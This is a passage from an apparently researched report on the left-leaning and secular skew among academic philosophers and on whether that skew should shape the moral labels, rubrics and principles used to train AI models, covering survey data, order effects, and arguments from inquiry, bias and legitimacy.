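Everyone in this group had an academic post, or was close to one, in 2009. The comparison therefore suggests that philosophers' views are mostly settled before or early in their careers, but it can't separate the views they had at 18 from those they formed in graduate school. Most philosophical training happens between those two points, so training could change philosophers' views a lot even if professors' views are very stable.

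If individuals rarely change their minds, the profession must change mainly as younger philosophers replace older ones. Bourget and Chalmers found signs of this. For example, the share of philosophers who believe in a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience) rose from 71.1% to 74.8% in the departments they tracked, but fell from 73.9% to 71.5% among people who answered both surveys. They attribute much of the gap between departmental and individual changes like these to younger philosophers who did not take the earlier survey.

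Objections to eating meat probably spread in a similar way, since they are more common among younger philosophers. But these philosophers did not simply bring their generation's opinion with them, because no more than 8% of any age group in the Pew survey called eating meat wrong. If selection alone explained the difference between the public's 4% and the profession's 45%, people who object to eating meat would have to be about 20 times as likely as others to become philosophers. They would still have to be about nine times as likely if 8% of potential philosophers objected at the start.

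That is harder to accept than the similar ratio for theists in the philosophy of religion, because most philosophy has nothing to do with animals. The verdict on meat therefore looks the most likely, among those on which philosophers differ most from the public, to be partly a result of training. The calculation can't show how much of that training was good arguments and how much was pressure to fit in.

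### Hostility and the choice of whom to hire

Hostility could produce a selection effect by driving people out of philosophy or discouraging them from entering. Peters and colleagues asked 794 participants, three-quarters of them on the left, how hostile their field was toward their political beliefs, how often they hid these beliefs from colleagues for fear of the consequences, and how often they thought colleagues would discriminate against them. The further right participants placed themselves, the more hostility they reported (*r* = 0.47). On a five-point scale, right-leaning participants averaged 1.5 points more than left-leaning ones, with moderates about halfway between.

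The researchers then asked participants how they would treat people and work from the other side. The table shows the share who said they would be negatively influenced at least occasionally.

| Decision | Left-leaning participants, about the right | Right-leaning participants, about the left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 32% | 20% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 42% | 23% |
| Inviting a speaker to a symposium | 38% | 12% |
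| Choosing between two equally qualified job candidates | 56% | 46% |

Left- and right-leaning philosophers were closest in their willingness to discriminate in hiring, but right-leaning candidates would still be much more likely to encounter it because the profession leans heavily left. With 75% of philosophers on the left and 14% on the right, about 42% of all philosophers would be left-leaning and willing, at least occasionally, to pass over a right-leaning candidate, compared with about 7% who would be right-leaning and willing to do the same to a left-leaning one. Most of this sixfold difference comes from the larger number of left-leaning philosophers, since it would still be more than fivefold if both sides were equally willing.

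In an earlier survey, which Peters and colleagues summarize, Yancey asked 160 American philosophers how learning a job applicant's party would affect their support. On a scale from 1 (greatly damage) to 7 (greatly enhance), with 4 as neutral, the average was 3.7 for a Republican and 4.2 for a Democrat. Even a preference this mild could matter when hiring committees choose among many strong candidates.

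These answers describe what people think they would do. Some philosophers may have understated their willingness to discriminate, since about half of the participants called discrimination against either side "not at all justified". Others may have exaggerated it, because a hypothetical choice has no consequences. Peters and colleagues reminded participants that the questions concerned the middle position on each side, but they did not ask separately about somewhat or very right-leaning people, whom participants might treat differently. One participant wrote that refusing to invite a far-right speaker did not imply refusing to invite someone from the center right. The percentages are also rough because, as discussed earlier, the sample may not represent the profession well.

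Of the 231 participants who left comments, 76 described hostility toward the right or its underrepresentation, and 28 described similar problems for the left. Many of these 28 were well to the left of their colleagues. One wrote that anarchists and Marxists face a hostile environment while liberals have no difficulty. Another said that a grant application had failed partly because the reviewer thought a feminist could not conduct a fair inquiry. Eleven comments were about pressure on moderate left-wingers from people further left, including one from a philosopher who had kept quiet about supporting Hillary Clinton in the primaries.

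These comments show conflicts that a single left-right scale hides. Participants further to the left still reported less hostility on average. In a further 34 comments, participants doubted that ideological bias was a problem. One denied that the rejection of conservative positions was bias "any more so than there is a bias against Creationists among biologists". Whether that comparison is fair depends on how much authority philosophers' verdicts deserve.

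Peters and colleagues say that their study does not directly show that hostility contributes to the political imbalance. Their counts by career stage allow a rough check, because if hostility kept driving conservatives out, the share of conservatives should fall as careers progress.

| Career stage | Participants | Left | Moderate | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 41 | 59% | 17% | 24% |
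| Graduate students | 300 | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 114 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Assistant professors | 87 | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Associate professors | 69 | 78% | 4% | 17% |
| Full professors | 70 | 73% | 16% | 11% |

The right-leaning share does not decline steadily after graduate school. Its biggest drop is between undergraduates and graduate students, but with only 41 undergraduates, a drop of that size could well be due to chance. The table also compares different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time. If philosophers who started 30 years ago were more conservative than today's beginners, the table might not show a loss of conservatives during their careers.

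Most of the political skew is probably already present by graduate school. Hostility could still have contributed to it. A conservative student who hears her professors joke about people like her may never apply for a PhD, and she would not appear in any survey of philosophers. Another might apply but keep her views to herself, or gradually give them up.

Self-censorship could affect moral labels even if it drove nobody out of philosophy. Participants were more reluctant to defend their own argument when it led to a right-leaning conclusion (an average of 2.61 out of 5) than a left-leaning one (1.94). Their reluctance about right-leaning conclusions was almost the same whatever their own politics. If panelists expect their colleagues to see their labels, those labels could lean further left than their private opinions. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping individual labels anonymous.

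The loss of women from the field is a separate kind of selection and would affect the labels differently. Women in philosophy object to meat and capital punishment more often than men in philosophy do, so their shortage can't explain why philosophers object to both more often than the public does.

### Whether training protects moral judgments

Defenders of philosophical expertise could say that it doesn't matter who enters the field, as long as training improves their judgment. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites research in which philosophers did unusually well on math problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. But careful reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy in the first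 place. In another study the paper cites, undergraduates who took a 40-hour lecture course in formal logic did not improve at the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule of the form "if P, then Q".

A more direct approach is to test whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on things that philosophers would call irrelevant, such as the order in which they read two cases. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this with three kinds of case. Some were trolley problems, and others concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who happens to get home safely. The rest compared doing harm with allowing it, as when one person snatches a life preserver from a drowning man and another declines to offer her own. Across the three kinds combined, order influenced philosophers about as much as it did other academics.

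The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted afterward. About 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. According to this doctrine, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated the switch case and a case in which someone pushes or drops a person in front of the runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when participants read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone to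 their death apparently felt some pressure to be consistent, and so judged the switch more harshly.

The order of the cases therefore affected whether many participants saw any difference between them. When the switch case came first, 24% gave it the same rating as pushing. When it came second, 45% did. The effect was not significantly smaller among philosophers in any analysis, although one analysis hinted at a slightly smaller effect (*p* = 0.08). Philosophers who specialized in ethics, claimed expertise on these very cases or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected than other philosophers. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the paired cases the same when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups was not significant, and the comparison included only 99 ethics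 specialists.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected their answers just as much. Participants reflected for only a minute or two, whereas a philosopher might spend months on an article, so the experiment is weak evidence about published arguments. It is better evidence about labeling, where an ethicist might judge dozens of cases in an afternoon.

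Wording had an even larger effect than order. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 of them for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

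One could defend these answers as rational. Mandel, whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss, argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. But then the wording should have mattered just as much in the second scenario participants read, and it mattered less. Experts on framing effects presumably also knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, yet they showed no sign of being less affected.

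The 2020 PhilPapers Survey also found the order effect on the trolley case, in a much larger group of philosophers. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89.2% would divert the trolley if they saw that question before the footbridge case, compared with 77.5% if they saw it afterward. (The published table reverses these two figures, but the accompanying text and the breakdown of answers support this reading.) Order hardly mattered for the survey's other questions, however, and the 2015 study did not replicate the 2012 finding that order affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect. In 2015, 59% endorsed it after one order and 62% after the other, which was not a significant difference.

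Order effects are real but may be confined to particular kinds of question. The switch case seems especially vulnerable because many people have no firm view on it and the footbridge case looks so similar. A philosopher who has opposed the death penalty for 20 years is unlikely to change her answer because of the preceding question. Order effects also have no inherent political or religious direction, so they can't explain why philosophers are more permissive than the public about abortion or stricter about meat.

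These order effects weaken one argument for trusting philosophers where they disagree with the public, which is that training removes irrelevant influences from moral judgment. If it did, the order in which two famous cases are presented should be one of the first influences to disappear. Philosophers could still have better reasons for their views on meat, because people can learn new facts and arguments without becoming immune to bias. A philosopher might be as easily swayed by the order of two trolley cases as someone without philosophical training, and still have changed her mind about factory farming after learning how the animals live.

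In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) give a slightly more favorable picture of expertise. They tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists were susceptible to some of them but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Training may therefore help with some biases and not others. A developer who wants to know which biases affect its own panel could give half the panelists a reordered or reworded version of the same cases and compare the two halves' labels.

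## The argument over whether the skew is a bias

People can agree on every survey figure about philosophers and still disagree about whether the skew is a bias. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. If he is right, a critic can't show that a panel is biased just by counting its atheists or Democrats, and must also show that its labels systematically depart from such a standard.

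A reviewer of Kelly's book thinks this definition is too broad. A basketball referee who misjudges the same kind of foul against both teams departs systematically from the rules, but seems incompetent rather than biased. The objection may be right about the ordinary meaning of "bias", but it matters less for moral labels, because a developer needs to correct a panel's labels if they are consistently wrong in one direction, whether the cause is prejudice or honest error.

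The main argument for trusting philosophers' labels despite the skew is that careful study produced the skew. Critics can respond that philosophers' views depend on accidents of background, that like-minded philosophers miss the mistakes they share, or that even correct labels would have no authority over people who reasonably disagree.

### The skew as a result of inquiry

Biologists overwhelmingly reject creationism, and few people would want a panel of biologists to include creationists in proportion to their share of the public. One could defend philosophers' unusual moral views in the same way:

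1. People who study moral questions carefully are more likely to answer them correctly.
2. Philosophers have studied moral questions more carefully than most people.
3. Where philosophers and the public differ, they differ largely because of that study.
4. So where they differ, philosophers are more likely to be right.

In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) defended something close to the first two premises when many leading philosophers denied that moral expertise existed. C. D. Broad had written that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Gilbert Ryle had argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about the difference, so an honest man is not an expert in anything.

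Singer replied that caring is not enough when values conflict, as when someone overpaid by a wealthy man must choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. Even someone deciding whether to eat meat should find out how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet would affect human health and the food supply. She should then combine these facts with her moral views, allowing that her taste for meat may be distorting her reasoning. Singer concluded that a person with plenty of time and practice in moral argument should reach sound conclusions more often than a person with neither.

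In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) described much of his own work as showing that common moral beliefs are inconsistent. For example, most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn those who fail to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. But Singer accepts that someone could resolve this inconsistency either by giving more to charity or by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown. A philosopher can show that one of the two beliefs must be given up, but needs a further reason to say which one.

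*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority think that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Philosophers are hardly neutral judges of the question. Those surveyed also disagreed about the nature of this expertise.

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, claims more modestly that moral philosophers can help people make better-informed choices by setting out the theoretical advantages and disadvantages of different positions, though people may still reasonably weigh these differently. This seems to support asking philosophers which considerations a good answer should cover more than it supports asking them for verdicts.

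The best reply to the argument from inquiry is that biologists' expertise can be tested in ways that philosophers' cannot. A biologist who thinks that whales descend from land mammals can predict what kinds of fossils will turn up in rocks of a certain age, and a skeptic can check. As Peters and colleagues point out, no experiment could settle whether abortion is murder. Testing whether people who follow philosophers' advice live better lives would require a prior view of what makes a life better. Cholbi argues more generally that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. A Catholic and a utilitarian might therefore choose different experts, and each could defend the choice by their own standards.

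Ethics has some independent tests. Anyone can check whether an argument is valid, whether its factual premises are true, and whether it contradicts its author's other beliefs. Passing these tests counts in a moral view's favor, but many conflicting views can pass them all. The argument from inquiry is therefore more persuasive when a verdict depends heavily on facts most people have never looked into, such as how chickens live on factory farms, than when it depends on a basic value judgment, such as whether an embryo has the moral status of a person.

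The third premise is also uncertain. Some of the skew probably existed before philosophers began their training, so that part can't count as a result of inquiry.

### Irrelevant influences

Even if training did change philosophers' views, they might have changed them for bad reasons. In 1961, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to do graduate work at Oxford rather than Harvard, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true just because of what their words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. He then read a famous article by Harvard's W. V. O. Quine arguing that there is no such distinction. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and rejected them.

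Cohen (2000), in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine in rejecting the analytic/synthetic distinction. He could not believe this was a coincidence. It seemed that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

Cohen worried even more about religion and politics. He imagined identical twins, separated at birth, who grow up to be a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. But each also realizes that she would almost certainly have had her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen's argument about such beliefs runs roughly as follows:

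1. It is irrational to hold a belief rather than its rival if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it unless you can justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better.
4. So their belief is irrational.

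Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, and Boot, in a paper also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, calls it fallacious. One worry is that the argument could undermine too much. *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022) considers how someone might use the same reasoning to challenge our belief that the earth is round, since we would have thought it flat if we had grown up among people who did. Cohen answered that people who think the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence. The twins can't honestly say anything similar about their churches.

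Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, offers a way to tell harmful influences from harmless ones. Suppose you take part in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The researchers then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, but they won't say which half. You can't reasonably conclude that you weren't misled because pet therapy works, since that assumes the belief in doubt. You have to set aside that belief and the arguments for it, and ask how likely it is that you were misled. The answer is about 50%, so you should be less confident.

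Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of error is not enough. If it were, nobody could believe anything, because nobody can prove from scratch that her own mind is reliable. She thinks Cohen probably should have been less confident, because he considered the two universities equally good and at least one of them was misleading its students. If he had known that Harvard's students were unusually prone to copying a charismatic teacher, he might reasonably have kept his view.

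By this standard, a philosopher need not doubt her support for abortion rights just because she would have opposed them if she had grown up in a conservative church, but she should worry if she learns that equally good philosophers in more conservative departments reach the opposite view after reading the same arguments. That would be hard to find out because so few philosophers lean right.

The obvious reply is that irrelevant influences affect everyone. Cohen's twins were religious believers, but an atheist sister raised in an atheist home would face the same problem. The public is no less affected, since even Christians' views on abortion differ widely from country to country. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, adds that dismissing opponents as biased is often unreasonable once we see what it requires. A critic would have to show that philosophers'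 backgrounds mislead them more than other people's do.

This reply succeeds against anyone who discredits philosophers because of their backgrounds but treats public opinion as a better guide to moral truth. If both groups are unreliable, a developer should be less confident in both. But people around the world grow up under many different influences, some of which may cancel out, while most philosophers in these surveys spend their working lives among secular, left-leaning colleagues. If that environment misleads them, it probably misleads many of them in the same direction.

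### Lost criticism

Peters (2018), in *Implicit bias, ideological bias, and epistemic risks in philosophy*, argues that political uniformity threatens the reliability of philosophers' beliefs. Peters, who also led the survey of philosophers' politics described earlier, is well to the left of center himself. His argument is conditional: it shows what would follow if conservatives are scarce in philosophy and their colleagues are biased against them. Applied to moral labels, it goes like this:

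1. People look for support for what they already believe and tend to overlook evidence against it, so they need critics to find their mistakes.
2. Philosophers need critics more than scientists do, because they can rarely check a moral claim by experiment.
3. Philosophers have few conservative colleagues and may not take those colleagues' objections seriously.
4. So the assumptions that left-leaning philosophers share get too little scrutiny, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

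Peters draws on the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who argued in 1990 that widely shared assumptions stay invisible until someone who rejects them explains the same facts without them. Peters's example comes from Alex Rajczi, a liberal who complains that political philosophers writing about the welfare state have concentrated on the libertarian objection that taxes violate people's liberty and neglected the conservative objection that particular programs are wasteful or unaffordable. Because these philosophers assume that a well-designed program would avoid such problems, the conservative objection hardly seems worth answering.

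Peters doubts that philosophers can raise the other side's objections themselves as well as people who hold the opposing view can. In experiments by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, people who heard someone play devil's advocate mainly thought of new arguments for their original view, and a person who disagreed was more useful than any form of role-playing. Skill in argument may not help. In another study that Peters cites, more intelligent people were better at finding arguments for their own side, but not much better at finding arguments for the other. A developer who wants objections to a draft label should therefore ask someone who actually rejects it.

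Like-minded people can also push one another toward more extreme views. Peters repeats a story from a philosopher who works on animal welfare and is strongly committed to the cause. The philosopher said that everyone was sensible on the Friday of a three-day conference, but by Sunday people were claiming that no animal experiment had ever produced useful knowledge.

If each philosopher has a 60% chance of being right about a question, and their errors are independent, the majority of a panel of five will be right about 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. But if all 101 had adopted the same teacher's opinion, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time. Real panels fall in between. If any two panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average label of 100 panelists is only about as precise as that of five independent ones. Nobody knows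 the actual correlation for philosophers, but even a modest one would make a large majority much weaker evidence.

Defenders of the field can reply that some views deserve to be excluded. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, argues that biases, understood neutrally as inclinations, are neither good nor bad in themselves. Any finite amount of evidence fits infinitely many theories, so people could learn nothing if they did not favor some theories from the start. She compares a bias to that of a coin that lands on one side more often than the other. A magician may use the coin harmlessly on stage, but it would be wrong to bet with it against people who think it is fair. By analogy, a secular panel might be unobjectionable if the developer describes it as secular, but not if the developer presents its labels as everyone's view.

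In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Fantl defends a stronger claim about ignoring opponents. He thinks that if you know an argument is misleading, you should not be open to changing your mind because of it, even if you can't find the flaw. For example, you can know that a short proof that 1 equals 2 contains an error before you find it. Fantl adds that you sometimes shouldn't engage with such arguments at all. McCormick disagrees with this last point in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). She argues that debating people whose claims you know to be false can be fruitful even if you don't intend to change your mind.

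Fantl's permission applies only to people who *know* that the other side is wrong. Philosophers could reasonably claim to know this about a defense of slavery, but the claim is much harder to make about a conservative argument on abortion or welfare, unless the argument from inquiry has already shown that philosophers have knowledge on these subjects. Peters answers the comparison with creationism in much the same way. He agrees that creationists have little to teach biologists and that some radical positions may be equally hopeless, but he sees no reason to think that left-leaning philosophers' moral views are as well supported as evolutionary biology.

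The case for exclusion is therefore convincing for only some views. It also can't justify the whole skew, because hostility in a department also affects people with good arguments.

### Legitimacy

Suppose that philosophers' labels are correct. Gabriel, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, gives a reason why a developer might still be wrong to build them into a model. Rawls observed that people hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument alone are unlikely to bring them to agree. The resulting argument is:

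1. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, and nobody can prove the answers to them all.
2. It is wrong to impose a moral doctrine on people who reasonably reject it, even if it is true.
3. Training a widely used AI system on philosophers' contested verdicts would impose those verdicts on its users.
4. So a developer should not train the system on them, even if they are correct.

Gabriel warns that encoding a single moral doctrine in a powerful technology could lead to domination. He suggests looking for an "overlapping consensus", Rawls's term for principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the main example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights promote welfare.

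Gabriel also describes Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone choosing a panel's labeling policy this way would not know whether they were a secular professor in Boston or a Muslim shopkeeper in Jakarta. Few people would then agree to let the professor's outlook settle every disputed question.

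The third premise is the most doubtful. Rawls was concerned with states, which can put people in prison. When a chatbot calls something wrong, the user can ignore it or ask another one. But a popular chatbot reaches far more people than a newspaper columnist does, and the columnist's readers usually know her views. Whether the chatbot's advice counts as an imposition probably depends on how many alternatives people have and whether the chatbot presents its answer as one view among several.

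Critics can also reply that majority opinion is sometimes unjust. In 1958, Broad signed a letter to The Times supporting the repeal of the British law against homosexual acts. Singer notes that clergymen did not generally support such reforms. An adviser at the time that refused to say anything most people would reject might have had little to offer a gay man who wanted to know whether he was doing something wrong. Gabriel accepts part of this point. He thinks developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices, even ones that are popular in a particular society.

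But this reply damages the case for copying public opinion more than the case for following Rawls. An overlapping consensus needs the agreement of minorities too, so a majority could not use it to condemn them. The harder problem is deciding whose objections count as reasonable. There may be almost nothing that everyone accepts if the developer excludes few people, but a developer that excludes many may end up imposing its own views.

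### Capital punishment

About 75% of philosophers consider capital punishment impermissible, compared with 39% of Americans in Gallup's poll. All four arguments are relevant to whether a developer should train a model to agree with the philosophers.

Anyone defending this verdict as a result of inquiry would have to separate its factual parts from its moral ones. Whether executions deter murder and how often courts condemn innocent people are factual questions, on which criminologists and lawyers know more than most ethicists. In his 2015 lecture, Singer describes Bertrand Russell's view that work of this kind can be scientific only once someone has chosen an end. If the end is the greatest happiness, researchers can study whether executions serve it. Their results would not help a person who thinks murderers should die because they deserve to, whatever the effect on happiness.

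It is also unclear how much of the verdict comes from studying ethics. About 43% of Americans with a definite view in Gallup's poll oppose the death penalty, compared with roughly 76% of philosophers working in the United States. Selection alone could explain this gap if opponents were about four times as likely as supporters to become philosophers, and training alone could if about 58% of the supporters who entered philosophy changed their minds. For meat, selection alone would require objectors to be about 20 times as likely as others to become philosophers, so the case that training changed philosophers' minds is weaker for the death penalty.

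A philosopher's country is an obvious irrelevant influence on her view of executions, but philosophers in the United States are only a little more accepting of them than their colleagues abroad. Political circles could matter more, but they also influence the public's views. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in some unclear cases an irrelevant influence gives a person reason to investigate further, without requiring her to give up the belief. That seems sensible here, so a philosopher who opposes executions and has never read a serious defense of retribution should probably read one before she labels the question.

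The worry about lost criticism is less serious for the profession than for a panel. Nearly 18% of philosophers think capital punishment is permissible, which is enough people to write articles and raise objections at conferences. But a panel of five philosophers chosen at random would include none of them about 38% of the time. The panelists could try to imagine what a supporter would say, but research on devil's advocates suggests they would do it badly.

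Both simple labels would fail on legitimacy, because a large share of Americans would reject each one. The two sides agree that the state should not execute innocent people and that defendants deserve a fair trial, so a panel could require answers to respect both principles. Appealing to human rights would add little, because people who believe in a right to life disagree about whether a murderer keeps it. An opponent of the death penalty might object that a neutral answer treats a grave injustice as a matter of opinion.

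Research could resolve some of these disagreements, but others depend on moral argument or on what the developer wants the labels to capture.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do executions deter murder? | Research in criminology |
| Does studying ethics turn people against the death penalty? | Surveys that follow students from before their first philosophy course |
| Do philosophers give its defenders a fair hearing? | Experiments in which reviewers judge equally good papers with opposite conclusions |
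| Do some murderers deserve to die? | Moral argument |
| Should a model condemn executions if half its users disagree? | A choice of target |

Only a developer who wants the morally correct answer needs to settle the first four questions. A developer who wants to reproduce American opinion can treat the 36-point gap between philosophers and the public as an error, regardless of which side has the better arguments. A developer who wants answers that both sides can accept does not have to decide whether murderers deserve to die.

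## Annotator studies and existing ethicist-labeled datasets

The skew among academic philosophers can affect an AI system only if philosophers label its training data, write the rubrics used to grade it, or draft the principles it learns from. Some philosophers now do each of these, but lay people still make the judgments in many moral datasets. Research on lay raters shows how much a rater's politics, gender or ethnicity tends to change their labels, and how much of that difference remains in a model trained on those labels.

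### Who labels moral datasets

Crowd workers, not philosophers, supplied most of the labels in the ETHICS dataset (2021), which Hendrycks and colleagues built to test whether models could predict ordinary moral judgments. *Where Paths Split* (2026) used about 32,000 of its examples to find the parts of a model that respond to questions about deontology and utilitarianism.

Several other datasets also rely on lay people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses two of them. In MoralChoice, annotators marked whether each action in 1,367 scenarios broke any of ten rules of common morality. Norm Bank is a crowdsourced collection of judgments on everyday situations. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), researchers collected 22,451 dilemmas and 684,360 replies from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. People who answer strangers' dilemmas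 on Reddit are not a random sample of the public, so replacing philosophers with them introduces a different skew.

According to *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 labeled the dilemmas in the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, and human annotators then checked the labels. The same paper describes UniMoral, a multilingual dataset that includes profiles of its annotators. These profiles let a developer check whose judgments she is using, which is impossible with most anonymous labels.

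*MoReBench* is the clearest recent example of a dataset written by philosophers. Its 1,000 scenarios come with 23,018 rubric criteria, or about 430 for each of the 53 experts who worked on them. The researchers looked for people with a PhD relating to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. About 64% of the experts had a doctorate (a category that includes law degrees), and the rest had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. The experts' average age was 39.

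The published description covers gender, age and country, but not religion, politics or ethnicity. The table compares the experts with respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey.

| Trait | *MoReBench* experts | PhilPapers respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% |
| United States | 55% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 17% | 11% |
| Canada | 11% | 7% |
| Six main English-speaking countries | 89% | 80% |
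| Theists | Not reported | 19% |
| Political orientation | Not reported | Not asked |

The experts look much like the profession, though slightly more Anglophone. Almost exactly 27% were women, the share estimated earlier for the philosophers PhilPapers invited. Two of the 53 experts were from India, one was from Korea, and none were from Africa, China or the Middle East.

The missing information includes whether the experts believe in God, which predicts some verdicts far better than gender or country does. If the experts were as secular as the PhilPapers respondents, about ten of the 53 would be theists. One expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed it, so if the pairing was random, about two-thirds of the rubrics would have involved no theist. Checking this estimate would require data on the experts' religious views, which the researchers could have published as totals without identifying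 anyone.

Philosophers can also serve as a comparison group instead of labelers. For *Discerning What Matters* (2025), researchers planned to compare models with both lay people and professional philosophers, and asked human raters to judge the moral skill in the answers. In that design, a philosopher's outlook matters only if the raters reward it, so the concern becomes the raters' own skew.

### Philosophers at AI companies

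Companies also employ philosophers directly. The best-documented case is Anthropic, where Amanda Askell, who has a PhD in philosophy from New York University, leads the team that shapes the character of the Claude models. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, describes her as the primary author of Claude's constitution, the document of principles mentioned earlier. Askell told Valentine that the document is meant to explain to Claude what matters, so that it can use good judgment in difficult cases.

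*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people and "several Claude models" as authors and acknowledges external reviewers without naming them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy also helped. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude generates training data from it, so a few authors can influence a very large number of examples. If their outlook is unusual in some respect, there is no large panel whose judgments could dilute it, although reviewers may object to particular passages.

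Anthropic has also discussed Claude's character with people outside philosophy. According to Scientific American, around 15 religious thinkers met with the company in late March 2026. Anthropic describes wider conversations with thinkers from religious, philosophical and humanist traditions and "a cross-section of political beliefs". It wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. Meetings like these could bring in considerations that a secular philosopher would miss. But the people consulted gave advice and didn't write the document, and a list of their names doesn't show which of their objections changed it.

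Critics have begun to examine the ethicists' own views. Sibarium (2026), in *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*, wrote about Anthropic's ethicists for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. Only 56% of the PhilPapers follow-up group endorsed moral realism, so an ethicist who doubts that morality is objective would not be unusual. We could also infer little from her doubts about how she would label a case, since a person can have them and still firmly oppose lying to the dying.

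OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a different aim in 2025, saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (quoted in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong*, 2026). Taken literally, this makes the public's views the target. The quote doesn't specify how to choose the weights, which could matter as much as whose opinions are included.

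### How raters' traits affect their labels

Researchers test whether labels depend on who supplies them by asking different people to judge the same items. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online platform. Each participant read five responses that a chatbot without safety filters gave to prompts related to gender. They rated each response for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time, counting any difference on a five-point scale.

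Ali and colleagues then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. For example, they report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from a regression for ordered ratings, so it most likely refers to the odds of a higher rating, not to the rating itself. The last column of the table converts the odds into the share of each group that would give a high rating if 50% of the comparison group did.

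| Group | Compared with | Rating | Reported difference | Share, if 50% in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
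| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

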